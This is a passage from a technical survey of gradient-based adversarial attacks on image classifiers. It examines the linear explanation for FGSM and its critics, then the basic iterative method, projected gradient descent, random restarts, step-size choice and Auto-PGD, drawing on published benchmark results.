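The MNIST perturbation was also large compared with those of earlier attacks. A change of 0.25 to all 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 7, about four times the norm of 1.7 at which Szegedy and colleagues had reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with L-BFGS. The networks differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much larger FGSM's perturbations are. According to Carlini and Wagner, FGSM's designers wanted speed and accepted adversarial images that were not as close as possible to the originals.

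FGSM works less well on ImageNet than these figures might suggest. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network with budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale and found error rates of only about 63% to 69%. A sixteenfold larger budget barely raised the error rate, although the linear approximation predicts a sixteenfold larger rise in the loss. According to Mądry and colleagues, the likely weakness is that FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to predict how the model behaves across the whole budget. They strongly discourage using FGSM on its own, either to attack models or to defend them.

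## Why a single linear step works: the linear explanation and its critics

FGSM makes many deep networks misclassify inputs, even though we might expect its linear approximation to be inaccurate for them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave far more linearly than people had assumed, and that this linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. As the logistic regression example showed, a linear score can change a lot when many inputs each change slightly.

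The linear explanation implies that adversarial examples fill broad regions of the space of images, and that an attacker needs the right direction more than the right point. This reversed the usual view. Researchers had speculated that adversarial examples came from extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. Szegedy and colleagues had compared them to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. That comparison places adversarial examples in tiny pockets scattered through the space.

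Networks contain nonlinear functions, but developers choose ones that stay close to linear because they make training easier. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, changes only negative numbers, which it replaces with zero. Developers who use S-shaped functions tune their networks to stay mostly on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this near-linearity also makes networks easy to attack.

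The linear explanation holds that linear functions with many inputs are easy to fool, and that trained networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them. Later work challenged both claims.

### The evidence from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network as ε changed. The logits followed straight segments. The network classified the image correctly only near the original and misclassified it over wide, unbroken ranges of ε. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, since a slightly longer step would carry the image out of a pocket. The straight segments are weaker evidence for the linear explanation than they seem, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so its logits must follow straight segments along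 any line. The plot also covers only one image.

Goodfellow and colleagues then tried a model that is far from linear. In a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, each unit responds strongly to inputs near a stored centre and very weakly to others. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. (Its outputs evidently don't have to sum to one, since the largest of ten softmax probabilities is always at least 10%.) They called such networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when fooled, but that term is generous, since the network was still wrong more than half the time. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and every deeper version that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training set.

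A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so a nearly linear network should be confident about meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, a one-layer softmax classifier on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

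"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two other explanations. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it used only one member. A single maxout network had an error rate of 89.4% in the earlier experiment, so averaging made little difference. The second was that a model would resist attack if it learned what real digits look like as well as how to label them. A model of this kind, with an error rate of 0.88% on ordinary digits, had an error rate of 97.5% under FGSM. These results rule out two possible remedies, but they don't show that linearity is the cause.

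### How straight the lines are

A ReLU network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, as long as none of its units switches between passing its input and outputting zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm for finding where these switches happen along a line between two images. If the input to a first-layer unit is −1 at the original image and +3 at the altered one, it crosses zero a quarter of the way along, because it changes at a constant rate. The algorithm splits the line at every such crossing. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer also change at a constant rate, so the algorithm can repeat the calculation for that layer. The whole process often takes only seconds for a network with more than 60,000 units.

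They applied it to lines running from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. The lines crossed many linear pieces, whereas each would have stayed within a single piece if the network were linear throughout the neighbourhood. The lines also crossed more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10 for normally trained networks.

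This refutes strict linearity, but Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the linear explanation doesn't depend on it, because a line can cross many pieces that all have nearly the same slope. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece along the line. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the linear approximation describes the network poorly at this range.

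As with logistic regression, however, FGSM loses nothing when the gradient changes only in length, even though a gradient that grew to three and a half times its length would give an error of 250%. The error measure mixes changes of length with changes of direction, so it can't show how misleading the original signs are. Sotoudeh and Thakur also chose lines along which the FGSM step had changed the network's answer, so the linear approximation had found a damaging direction every time. Their results show that the approximation predicts the network's output badly, but not that it is useless for choosing a direction. The poor predictions may help explain why Kurakin and colleagues gained so little from a sixteenfold larger budget on ImageNet.

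Another of their findings fits the phrase "too linear" less well. Along the FGSM lines, normally trained networks had about three times as many pieces as networks trained with DiffAI, a method designed to make networks provably robust. Networks trained on multi-step attacks had fewer pieces than normal ones on CIFAR-10 but slightly more on MNIST. The DiffAI networks were thus more linear but also harder to attack. This is possible because an attacker needs the slope to be steep compared with the margin, and a linear function can have a gentle slope.

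### Proofs for random networks

Near-linearity is easier to prove for networks that have not been trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

f(x) = (a_1ψ(w_1·x) + a_2ψ(w_2·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)) / √k

The input x has d coordinates and Euclidean length √d, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. Each of the k hidden units has random Gaussian weights w with variance 1/d and applies the nonlinear function ψ. Each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

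With high probability, the output is no larger than some constant that doesn't depend on d, and the length of the gradient is also roughly constant. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. The network is therefore almost linear well beyond the distance needed to bring its output to zero, so one step along the gradient (or against it, if the output is positive) reverses the output's sign. The step has a roughly constant length, while the input has length √d, so the size of the perturbation relative to the input shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is 1/28 for 784 inputs.

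The proof works only for certain widths k. If ψ is smooth, k can range from a constant to a limit that grows almost exponentially with d. For ReLU, k must be at least on the order of d·log²(d) and well below exp(d^0.24). Daniely and Schacham had already shown that repeated gradient steps succeed when k is much smaller than d. The two results did not cover ReLU networks with widths close to d, and Bubeck and colleagues also left exponentially wide networks open.

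In simulations with one hidden layer, a gradient step reversed the sign of the output for all the sampled inputs once d and k exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers also reached 100%, though at larger sizes. The success rate alone is weak evidence, because the search allowed very long steps, which at d = 50 could exceed the length of the input. The smallest sufficient step size is stronger evidence, since it stayed about the same as d grew, as the theory predicts.

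The theorems concern the plain gradient step, whose size is naturally measured in the L2 norm. But the networks are nearly linear in every direction, so the same reasoning should cover a sign step of similar Euclidean length when the gradient is spread over many input coordinates. Bubeck and colleagues also note that, for ReLU networks, one direction shared by all inputs would work in place of the gradient. This fits the 2014 view that the direction matters more than the starting point.

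Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri studied deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a wider class of nonlinear functions. It proves that, as the input dimension and the width both grow, a suitable step reverses the sign of the output with high probability while its size relative to the input tends to zero. The proof gives a rate for this decrease only when the steepness of the nonlinear function is bounded.

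Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. The theorems do confirm that near-linearity and high dimension are enough for a one-step attack to succeed on these random networks. But random networks are untrained, and the trained networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured were much less linear. Bubeck and colleagues also point out that adversarial training can produce networks that resist one-step attacks fairly well.

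### Why high dimension is not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument from dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The effect of a perturbation on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, provided the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio then stays constant, so extra pixels give the attacker no advantage.

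To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. They needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to make the classifiers misclassify 99% of the digits. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

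This doesn't contradict the theorems about random networks. With random weights, the pixels' contributions to the score mostly cancel, so the score stays small while the attacker's effect grows with the number of pixels. In a trained classifier, the weights follow the pattern in the data, so the contributions reinforce each other. Enlarging an image favours Tanay and Griffin's argument because each new pixel mostly repeats what its neighbours show. Adding pixels makes a classifier more vulnerable only if they strengthen the attack faster than they strengthen the evidence for the correct class.

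They also constructed a linear problem with 10,000 pixels and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which a person would also find ambiguous. This is a counterexample to Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples, though it is consistent with their weaker claim that a linear model with enough inputs "can" have them.

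Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary tilts towards the data. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, x_1 and x_2, where x_1 is close to 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x_2 is always within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses only x_1 is hard to fool, because an attacker has to change x_1 by about 1. A classifier with the score x_1 + 100x_2 gives the same answers on ordinary images, but changing x_2 by about 0.01 is enough to reach the boundary. The weight given to x_2 strongly affects robustness but hardly affects accuracy, because the data barely vary in that direction.

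They measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. When they replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with noise, a classifier with suitable regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) tilted by about 3 degrees. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the noise, and tilted by 87 degrees. The perturbations that then fooled it were barely visible and looked like the meaningless high-frequency patterns that fool deep networks. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees.

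From this they conjectured that a similar kind of overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable. One of their own results is evidence against that. When they rescaled each pixel to have the same variance before training, the error rate on new digits fell to 1.2%, but the tilt rose to about 85 degrees. Overfitting normally means that a classifier does worse on new images, but this one became more accurate on them while also becoming easier to attack.

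### Features that predict well but break easily

Directions in which images vary very little might carry information about the class. In the two-number example, suppose the second number is now about 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. It then reliably predicts the class, and training will give it a large weight because that lowers the loss. A change of only 0.02 turns it into equally strong evidence for the wrong class.

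Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image datasets are full of such signals. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that f tends to agree with the label;
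- f is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of every image.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training favors features only for how well they predict the label, so it does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain information that helps to classify ordinary images. They built a new training set as follows:

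1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Find a small perturbation that makes a normally trained network classify the image as a cat.
3. Add the perturbed image to the new training set with the label "cat".

To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers on them and tested those classifiers on ordinary, correctly labelled images. They chose the target class at random in one version of the dataset and based it on the original class in the other, so that, for instance, every dog was labelled "cat".

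| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the classifiers had learned something real from the perturbations. With random targets, however, a perturbation might slightly alter the robust features too. Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. The version with fixed targets avoids the problem. Its training images of dogs are labeled "cat", so a classifier that relied on the visible dog would call ordinary dogs cats and score badly. The 43.7% therefore has to come from the perturbations.

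In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build images that kept only the features that network used. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same values in the network's last layer before the logits. Ordinary training on these images gave a classifier with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

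In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the kinds of model that people use. But Ilyas and colleagues changed only the data and obtained a more robust classifier from ordinary training, so the model family can't be the whole cause. The two explanations are otherwise compatible. Linearity explains how thousands of faint changes add up to a large change in a score, and fragile features explain why training produces weights that respond to those changes. The evidence for fragile features is only indirect for FGSM, because the experiment used perturbations optimised towards a chosen class instead of single steps away from the correct one.

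Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works through predictive features. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes between fragile features that respond to artefacts of the dataset and those that respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are tied to patterns a person would recognise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the cases Nakkiran identified "adversarial bugs". It attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of trained weights, and separates them from examples that add or remove features of the data.

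## Taking many small steps: the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses its sign to take a single step as large as the budget allows. That step can overshoot. Suppose an image has one pixel, changing it by d raises the loss by d − 5d², and the budget is 0.2. The slope at the original image is 1, so the linear approximation predicts that a full step will raise the loss by 0.2. But the loss peaks at d = 0.1 and then falls. At d = 0.2 the gain is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the full step leaves the loss unchanged.

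An attacker who takes steps of 0.05, and recomputes the slope (1 − 10d) after each one, does better:

| Change so far, d | Gain in loss | Slope | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | none |

The attacker stops at the peak with half the budget unspent.

With many pixels, recomputing the gradient also helps because the right direction for one pixel can depend on how the others have changed. In the cat photograph, for example, changes to other pixels could reverse the sign of one pixel's derivative. An attack that recomputes the gradient would then switch from darkening that pixel to brightening it.

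### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, turned this idea into the basic iterative method (BIM). Their paper is mainly about whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, and BIM was one of the attacks they used to make the images. It takes two lines:

X_0 = X

X_(N+1) = Clip{X_N + α · sign(∇ₓJ(X_N, y))}

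The first line starts the attack at the original image X. The second takes the image after N steps, computes the input gradient there, and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips the result so that no pixel has strayed too far. For a pixel with original value X and proposed new value X′, on the scale from 0 to 255, the clipping formula is

Clip{X′} = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

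The inner maximum raises X′ if it is below 0 or below X − ε, and the outer minimum lowers it if it is above 255 or above X + ε. With a budget of ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116, and one that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255. The formula compares each new value with the original image, not the previous step, so the total change stays within the budget however many steps the attacker takes.

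Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, and ran the attack for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 for a budget of 8, 20 for a budget of 16 and 36 for a budget of 32. They chose the number by rule of thumb, to let pixels reach the edge of the budget without making the experiments too computationally demanding. At a budget of 16, a pixel needs 16 steps in one direction to reach the edge. The four spare steps allow for two in the wrong direction, since each takes another step to undo.

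They compared BIM with FGSM on an Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and budgets from 2 to 128. As in their other ImageNet tests, increasing the budget up to 32 did little to strengthen FGSM. Accuracy fell to almost zero only as the budget approached 128, where the noise made the images unrecognisable even to people, so little can be learned about the network from that result. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48, with perturbations that left the content of the image intact. Raising BIM's budget further did not make it more effective. BIM also requires more computation than FGSM, with twenty gradient computations instead of one at a budget of 16.

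### Projected gradient descent

The best-known version of the repeated attack comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They recognised that BIM is a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising a function under constraints, and they added a random start. Under a max-norm budget the attack works like this:

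1. Add to each pixel a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its derivative's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget, and into the valid range of pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the attacker can afford it, start again from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any run produces an error.

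The formula that Mądry and colleagues print for the repeated step mistakenly uses the gradient at x, the original image, instead of the gradient at the current image. Followed literally, it would keep each pixel moving in the same direction from one step to the next, and after enough steps it would produce exactly the FGSM image. Their code must have recomputed the gradient, because PGD clearly beats FGSM in their results.

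Researchers use the two names loosely. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, credit the "PGD-attack" to both groups and allow it to start at either the original image or a random point near it. Under a max-norm budget, BIM is PGD without the random start.

In this attack, projected gradient descent increases the loss L. It is called "descent" because optimisation methods conventionally minimise something, and maximising L is the same as minimising −L. With the cross-entropy loss, −L is the logarithm of the correct class's likelihood, so the attack lowers that logarithm.

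### What projection does

Projecting a point onto a set means replacing it with the nearest point in the set. Under the max norm, the set of allowed images is a box with one dimension per pixel, and clipping each coordinate separately gives the nearest point in the box. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that BIM's clipping is therefore a projection.

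For the L2 norm, the allowed perturbations form a ball of radius ε. If a perturbation is too long, the nearest point in the ball lies in the same direction at distance ε, so the attacker multiplies the perturbation by ε divided by its length. For example, a two-pixel perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so with a budget of 0.25 the L2 projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2). The max-norm projection clips the original perturbation to (0.25, 0.25), which points in a different direction because the second value shrinks by a larger fraction than the first.

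An L2 attacker must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Rescaling the perturbation to fit the L2 limit and then clipping the pixel values gives an image that obeys both limits, though not always the nearest such image. The attacker also steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, as in the one-step L2 attack.

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, describe PGD as a step-by-step approximation of a continuous path. A point starts at the original image and moves so as to increase the loss. When it reaches a face of the box that bounds the perturbation, it slides along that face and keeps increasing the loss in the remaining directions. In their account, FGSM is the crudest approximation of this path, with a single step as long as the entire perturbation budget.

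They also claim to prove that, for suitably smooth losses, a version of this path gives the best possible perturbation once they nudge it away from places where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a peak. Their proof only covers the standard conditions for a local maximum, and a loss can have many local maxima of different heights. Where the climb ends then depends on where it begins, which is why attackers start from random points.

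### A hundred thousand random starts

Mądry and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test how much the starting point matters. They attacked both normally trained networks and networks trained on PGD perturbations. The second kind of training adjusts the weights to minimise the same loss that the attack tries to maximise. For five test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising.

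The runs ended in many different places. The final images were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dropped and then rose again, so the maxima were separate peaks. Even at the low point between them, the loss was considerably higher than at a random point.

The local maxima had almost the same loss, however. For each image, the 100,000 final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers, and they were much lower on the PGD-trained networks. It therefore makes little difference which maximum an attacker reaches from a random starting point.

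Some of these perturbations even pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and they resembled that gradient less as the budget grew. This limits the 2014 view that an attacker mainly needs the right direction. At larger budgets there are many damaging directions, and an attacker can find only some of them from the initial gradient.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the narrow clusters that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better maxima than PGD does. They called PGD the "ultimate" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attack uses slopes but not curvature. If they were right, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a code need only resist attackers with realistic computing power.

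They admitted that isolated, much higher peaks could exist, but argued that gradient methods would rarely find them. The experiment shows only that PGD does about as well from one random start as from another on a handful of images, not the broader conjecture. A method that chose its starting points more cleverly, or moved differently between them, might still do better.

### How the attacks rank on trained networks

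Mądry and colleagues then measured how often their PGD-trained networks still gave the right answer under attack.

| Test set and budget | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | None | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | None | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
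| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The steps were 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on MNIST. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points. The difference between the attacks matters much less on an undefended network, because FGSM leaves little accuracy for PGD to remove. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of a normally trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues also found that at small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD.

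Extra starts helped the attack even though the final losses were so similar. With 40 steps, going from one start to twenty lowered the MNIST accuracy by 2.8 points. On the images that account for this drop, some runs ended just short of an error and others just past it, so a small difference in loss was enough to change the predicted label.

They also ran PGD on Carlini and Wagner's logit-based objective. This attack was slightly weaker than PGD on the cross-entropy loss, leaving accuracy at 46.8% on CIFAR-10 after 30 steps and 94.0% on MNIST after 40 steps. At the time, no attack in their own tests beat PGD by a wide margin.

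### What became of the conjecture

To invite stronger tests, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, set up a public competition to attack an MNIST network trained in the same way. They first kept its weights secret, then released them in October 2017 and kept a ranking of white-box attacks until 2022. The budget was again 0.3. These are some of the entries:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
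|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 starts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Interval attack | February 2019 | 88.42% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Nearly four years of work lowered the accuracy to 1.62 points below what PGD with 50 starts had achieved. Whether that refutes the conjecture depends on what counts as "significantly better", which Mądry and colleagues never defined. The ranking is also an indirect test, because it counts errors, while the conjecture is about the height of the loss. On balance, though, the ranking favors their conjecture. Other attacks found few weaknesses that PGD had missed, even though they had a good opportunity to do so on a network trained specifically to resist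 PGD.

*Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) explicitly set out to disprove the conjecture. It argues that agreement among 100,000 random starts does not show that no gradient attack can do better. From each random start, its interval attack computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output over a region, uses them to pick a promising part of the budget, and runs PGD from there. The attack found higher losses than PGD had from 100,000 random starts. The criticism of the random starts is right, but the attack stretches the meaning of "first-order", because bounds over a region take knowledge of the weights and more than a gradient at a point. The conjecture covered only attackers who use gradients of the loss.

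Output-diversified starts are closer to ordinary PGD. As *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains, two random starting images can differ in every pixel and still produce almost the same logits. The runs that follow then tend to produce similar results, which wastes the extra restarts. To avoid this, the attacker ignores the loss for the first few steps and pushes the logits in a random direction. The attack then starts from points where the network's outputs differ. This gave 88.13% on the challenge network, about 1.5 points below PGD with 50 ordinary starts, using only gradients.

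Square Attack is the more surprising entry because it uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It beat PGD with 50 starts, so even on this network the gradient sometimes leads away from errors that random search can find.

### Step size, the weak point

PGD requires the attacker to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make it weaker than FGSM. If the step is too small, the attack ends before it can use its full budget. Starting from the original input, ten steps of 0.01 can change each value by at most 0.1, which is only a third of a budget of 0.3.

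*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, initially made this mistake and found, oddly, that PGD was weaker than FGSM on two datasets. After a reviewer objected, the team tested different step sizes. PGD was weakest at 0.01, the step size they had considered conventional. It improved steadily as the step size grew and overtook FGSM at 0.05. The team now recommends a step size equal to the budget divided by the number of steps. This lets a value move from the original input to the edge of the budget, but only if every step moves it in the same direction. BIM takes 25% more steps than this minimum at budgets up to 16, which leaves some room for a value to reverse direction.

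Too large a step causes a different failure. In the one-pixel example, steps of 0.05 happen to land exactly on the peak at 0.1, but steps of 0.04 take the pixel to 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12, where the slope is negative. The next step returns it to 0.08, and the attack alternates between 0.08 and 0.12 forever. Its gain stays at 0.048, just below the maximum of 0.05.

This happens because the sign function makes the step as long near the peak as far from it. If the attacker moved by 0.05 times the slope, the pixel would go to 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 and so on, halving its distance from the peak each time. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* treats the sign step as an ordinary gradient step whose length depends on the gradient, and notes that this choice of length can prevent convergence even in convex problems, the easiest class to optimise.

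The alternation can also be used to end an attack early. A fixed-step attack has no randomness after its start, so if it returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats the same loop until it runs out of steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) detects these loops and stops the attack. It reports similar or better results than other attacks with much less computation, and the attacker can use the saved steps for a new random start.

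### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein wanted an attack that needs no tuning, so that researchers couldn't overestimate a network's robustness by choosing a poor step size. They objected that the usual PGD uses a fixed step size, doesn't adjust to whether the loss is still rising, and behaves the same whether the attacker allows 20 steps or 1,000. It also usually stops improving early, so a large number of steps doesn't show that an attack was strong. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to explore the allowed perturbations and shortens them when progress slows.

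The first step has size 2ε, the full width of each pixel's allowed range, so a sign step moves each pixel to one edge of that range, wherever it started.

Later steps include momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. If z is the image that an ordinary PGD step from x_k would give, and P stands for projection, the next image is

x_(k+1) = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_(k−1)))

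Suppose a pixel went up by 4 levels last time. If the new step alone would raise it by 4 again, the pixel rises by 3 + 1 = 4, but if the new step alone would lower it by 4, the pixel falls by only 3 − 1 = 2. Momentum reduces the back-and-forth movement that large steps produce.

The algorithm reviews its step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and the intervals then shrink by three percentage points at a time to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

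- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

Whenever it halves the step, it also resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. A shorter step makes the search more local, and the best place to search locally is around that image. In the one-pixel example, an attack alternating between 0.08 and 0.12 would return to one of those points with a step of 0.02 and reach the peak in one step. If all eight checkpoints led to a halving, the step would shrink from 2ε to ε/128.

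The attacker chooses only the number of steps. With more steps, the exploring phase lasts longer, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist max-norm attacks. They compared it with six settings of PGD, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss and the same number of steps, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six settings on 32 of the 43 networks. This is a demanding comparison because running all six settings on each network takes six times the computation. Auto-PGD lost mainly on networks where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best, which Croce and Hein attribute to defences that make the gradients misleading.

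Auto-PGD had only a small advantage on average, leaving 54.00% accuracy against 54.84% for the PGD setting that did best most often, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. A sensible fixed step is therefore nearly as effective, and Auto-PGD is mainly useful for avoiding a bad one. The gap was wider on the networks from Mądry and colleagues. A single Auto-PGD run of 100 steps lowered the MNIST challenge network's accuracy to 90.57%, compared with 92.52% for ordinary PGD with 100 steps. This is also a fairer test of the conjecture than most of the challenge entries, because Auto-PGD uses the same loss and the same kind of gradient as PGD. One run of PGD clearly misses some adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks can find, although PGD with 50 starts lowered accuracy more than the single Auto-PGD run did, to 89.62%.

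*Stop Walking in Circles!* disputes the ranking. In its experiments on newer architectures, with neither attack retuned, PGD with a fixed step was often stronger than Auto-PGD, and random restarts helped only marginally. The average gap in Croce and Hein's own results was less than a point, so it isn't surprising that different networks could reverse the order. Auto-PGD is still a standard tool, partly because it belongs to AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), a paper on a new kind of robust network, still describes Auto-PGD's step rule in detail.

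### Following the attack step by step

Most studies report only the endpoint of PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded its whole path, using a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule trained one copy of the network normally and two on a mixture of ordinary and PGD images, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack took 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget.

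| Training | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD, budget 0.1 | Under PGD, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule found that the loss rose along nearly the same curve on the two PGD-trained networks, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440. He concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the networks' accuracies differ by almost 60 points. But that difference appears at a budget of 0.2, and he drew the curves at 0.1, where the accuracies are 73.0% and 75.3%. Networks that are about equally robust at a given budget should have similar curves there, so only the curves at 0.2 could support his conclusion.

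He preferred to count the steps until the first error, and found that this count separated the three networks clearly. On the normal network, most images failed right after the first step, as one would expect from FGSM's success on undefended networks. The separation between the other two is harder to accept, because most images on both never fail, so the step count can't distinguish them by much. By his accuracy figures, about 85% of the images that the first PGD-trained network had classified correctly survived the attack at a budget of 0.1, and about 89% did so on the second.

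Durgule's loss curves levelled off before the twentieth step, and he took this as a sign that 20 steps were enough. They may not have been, since Croce and Hein saw fixed-step attacks level off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached.

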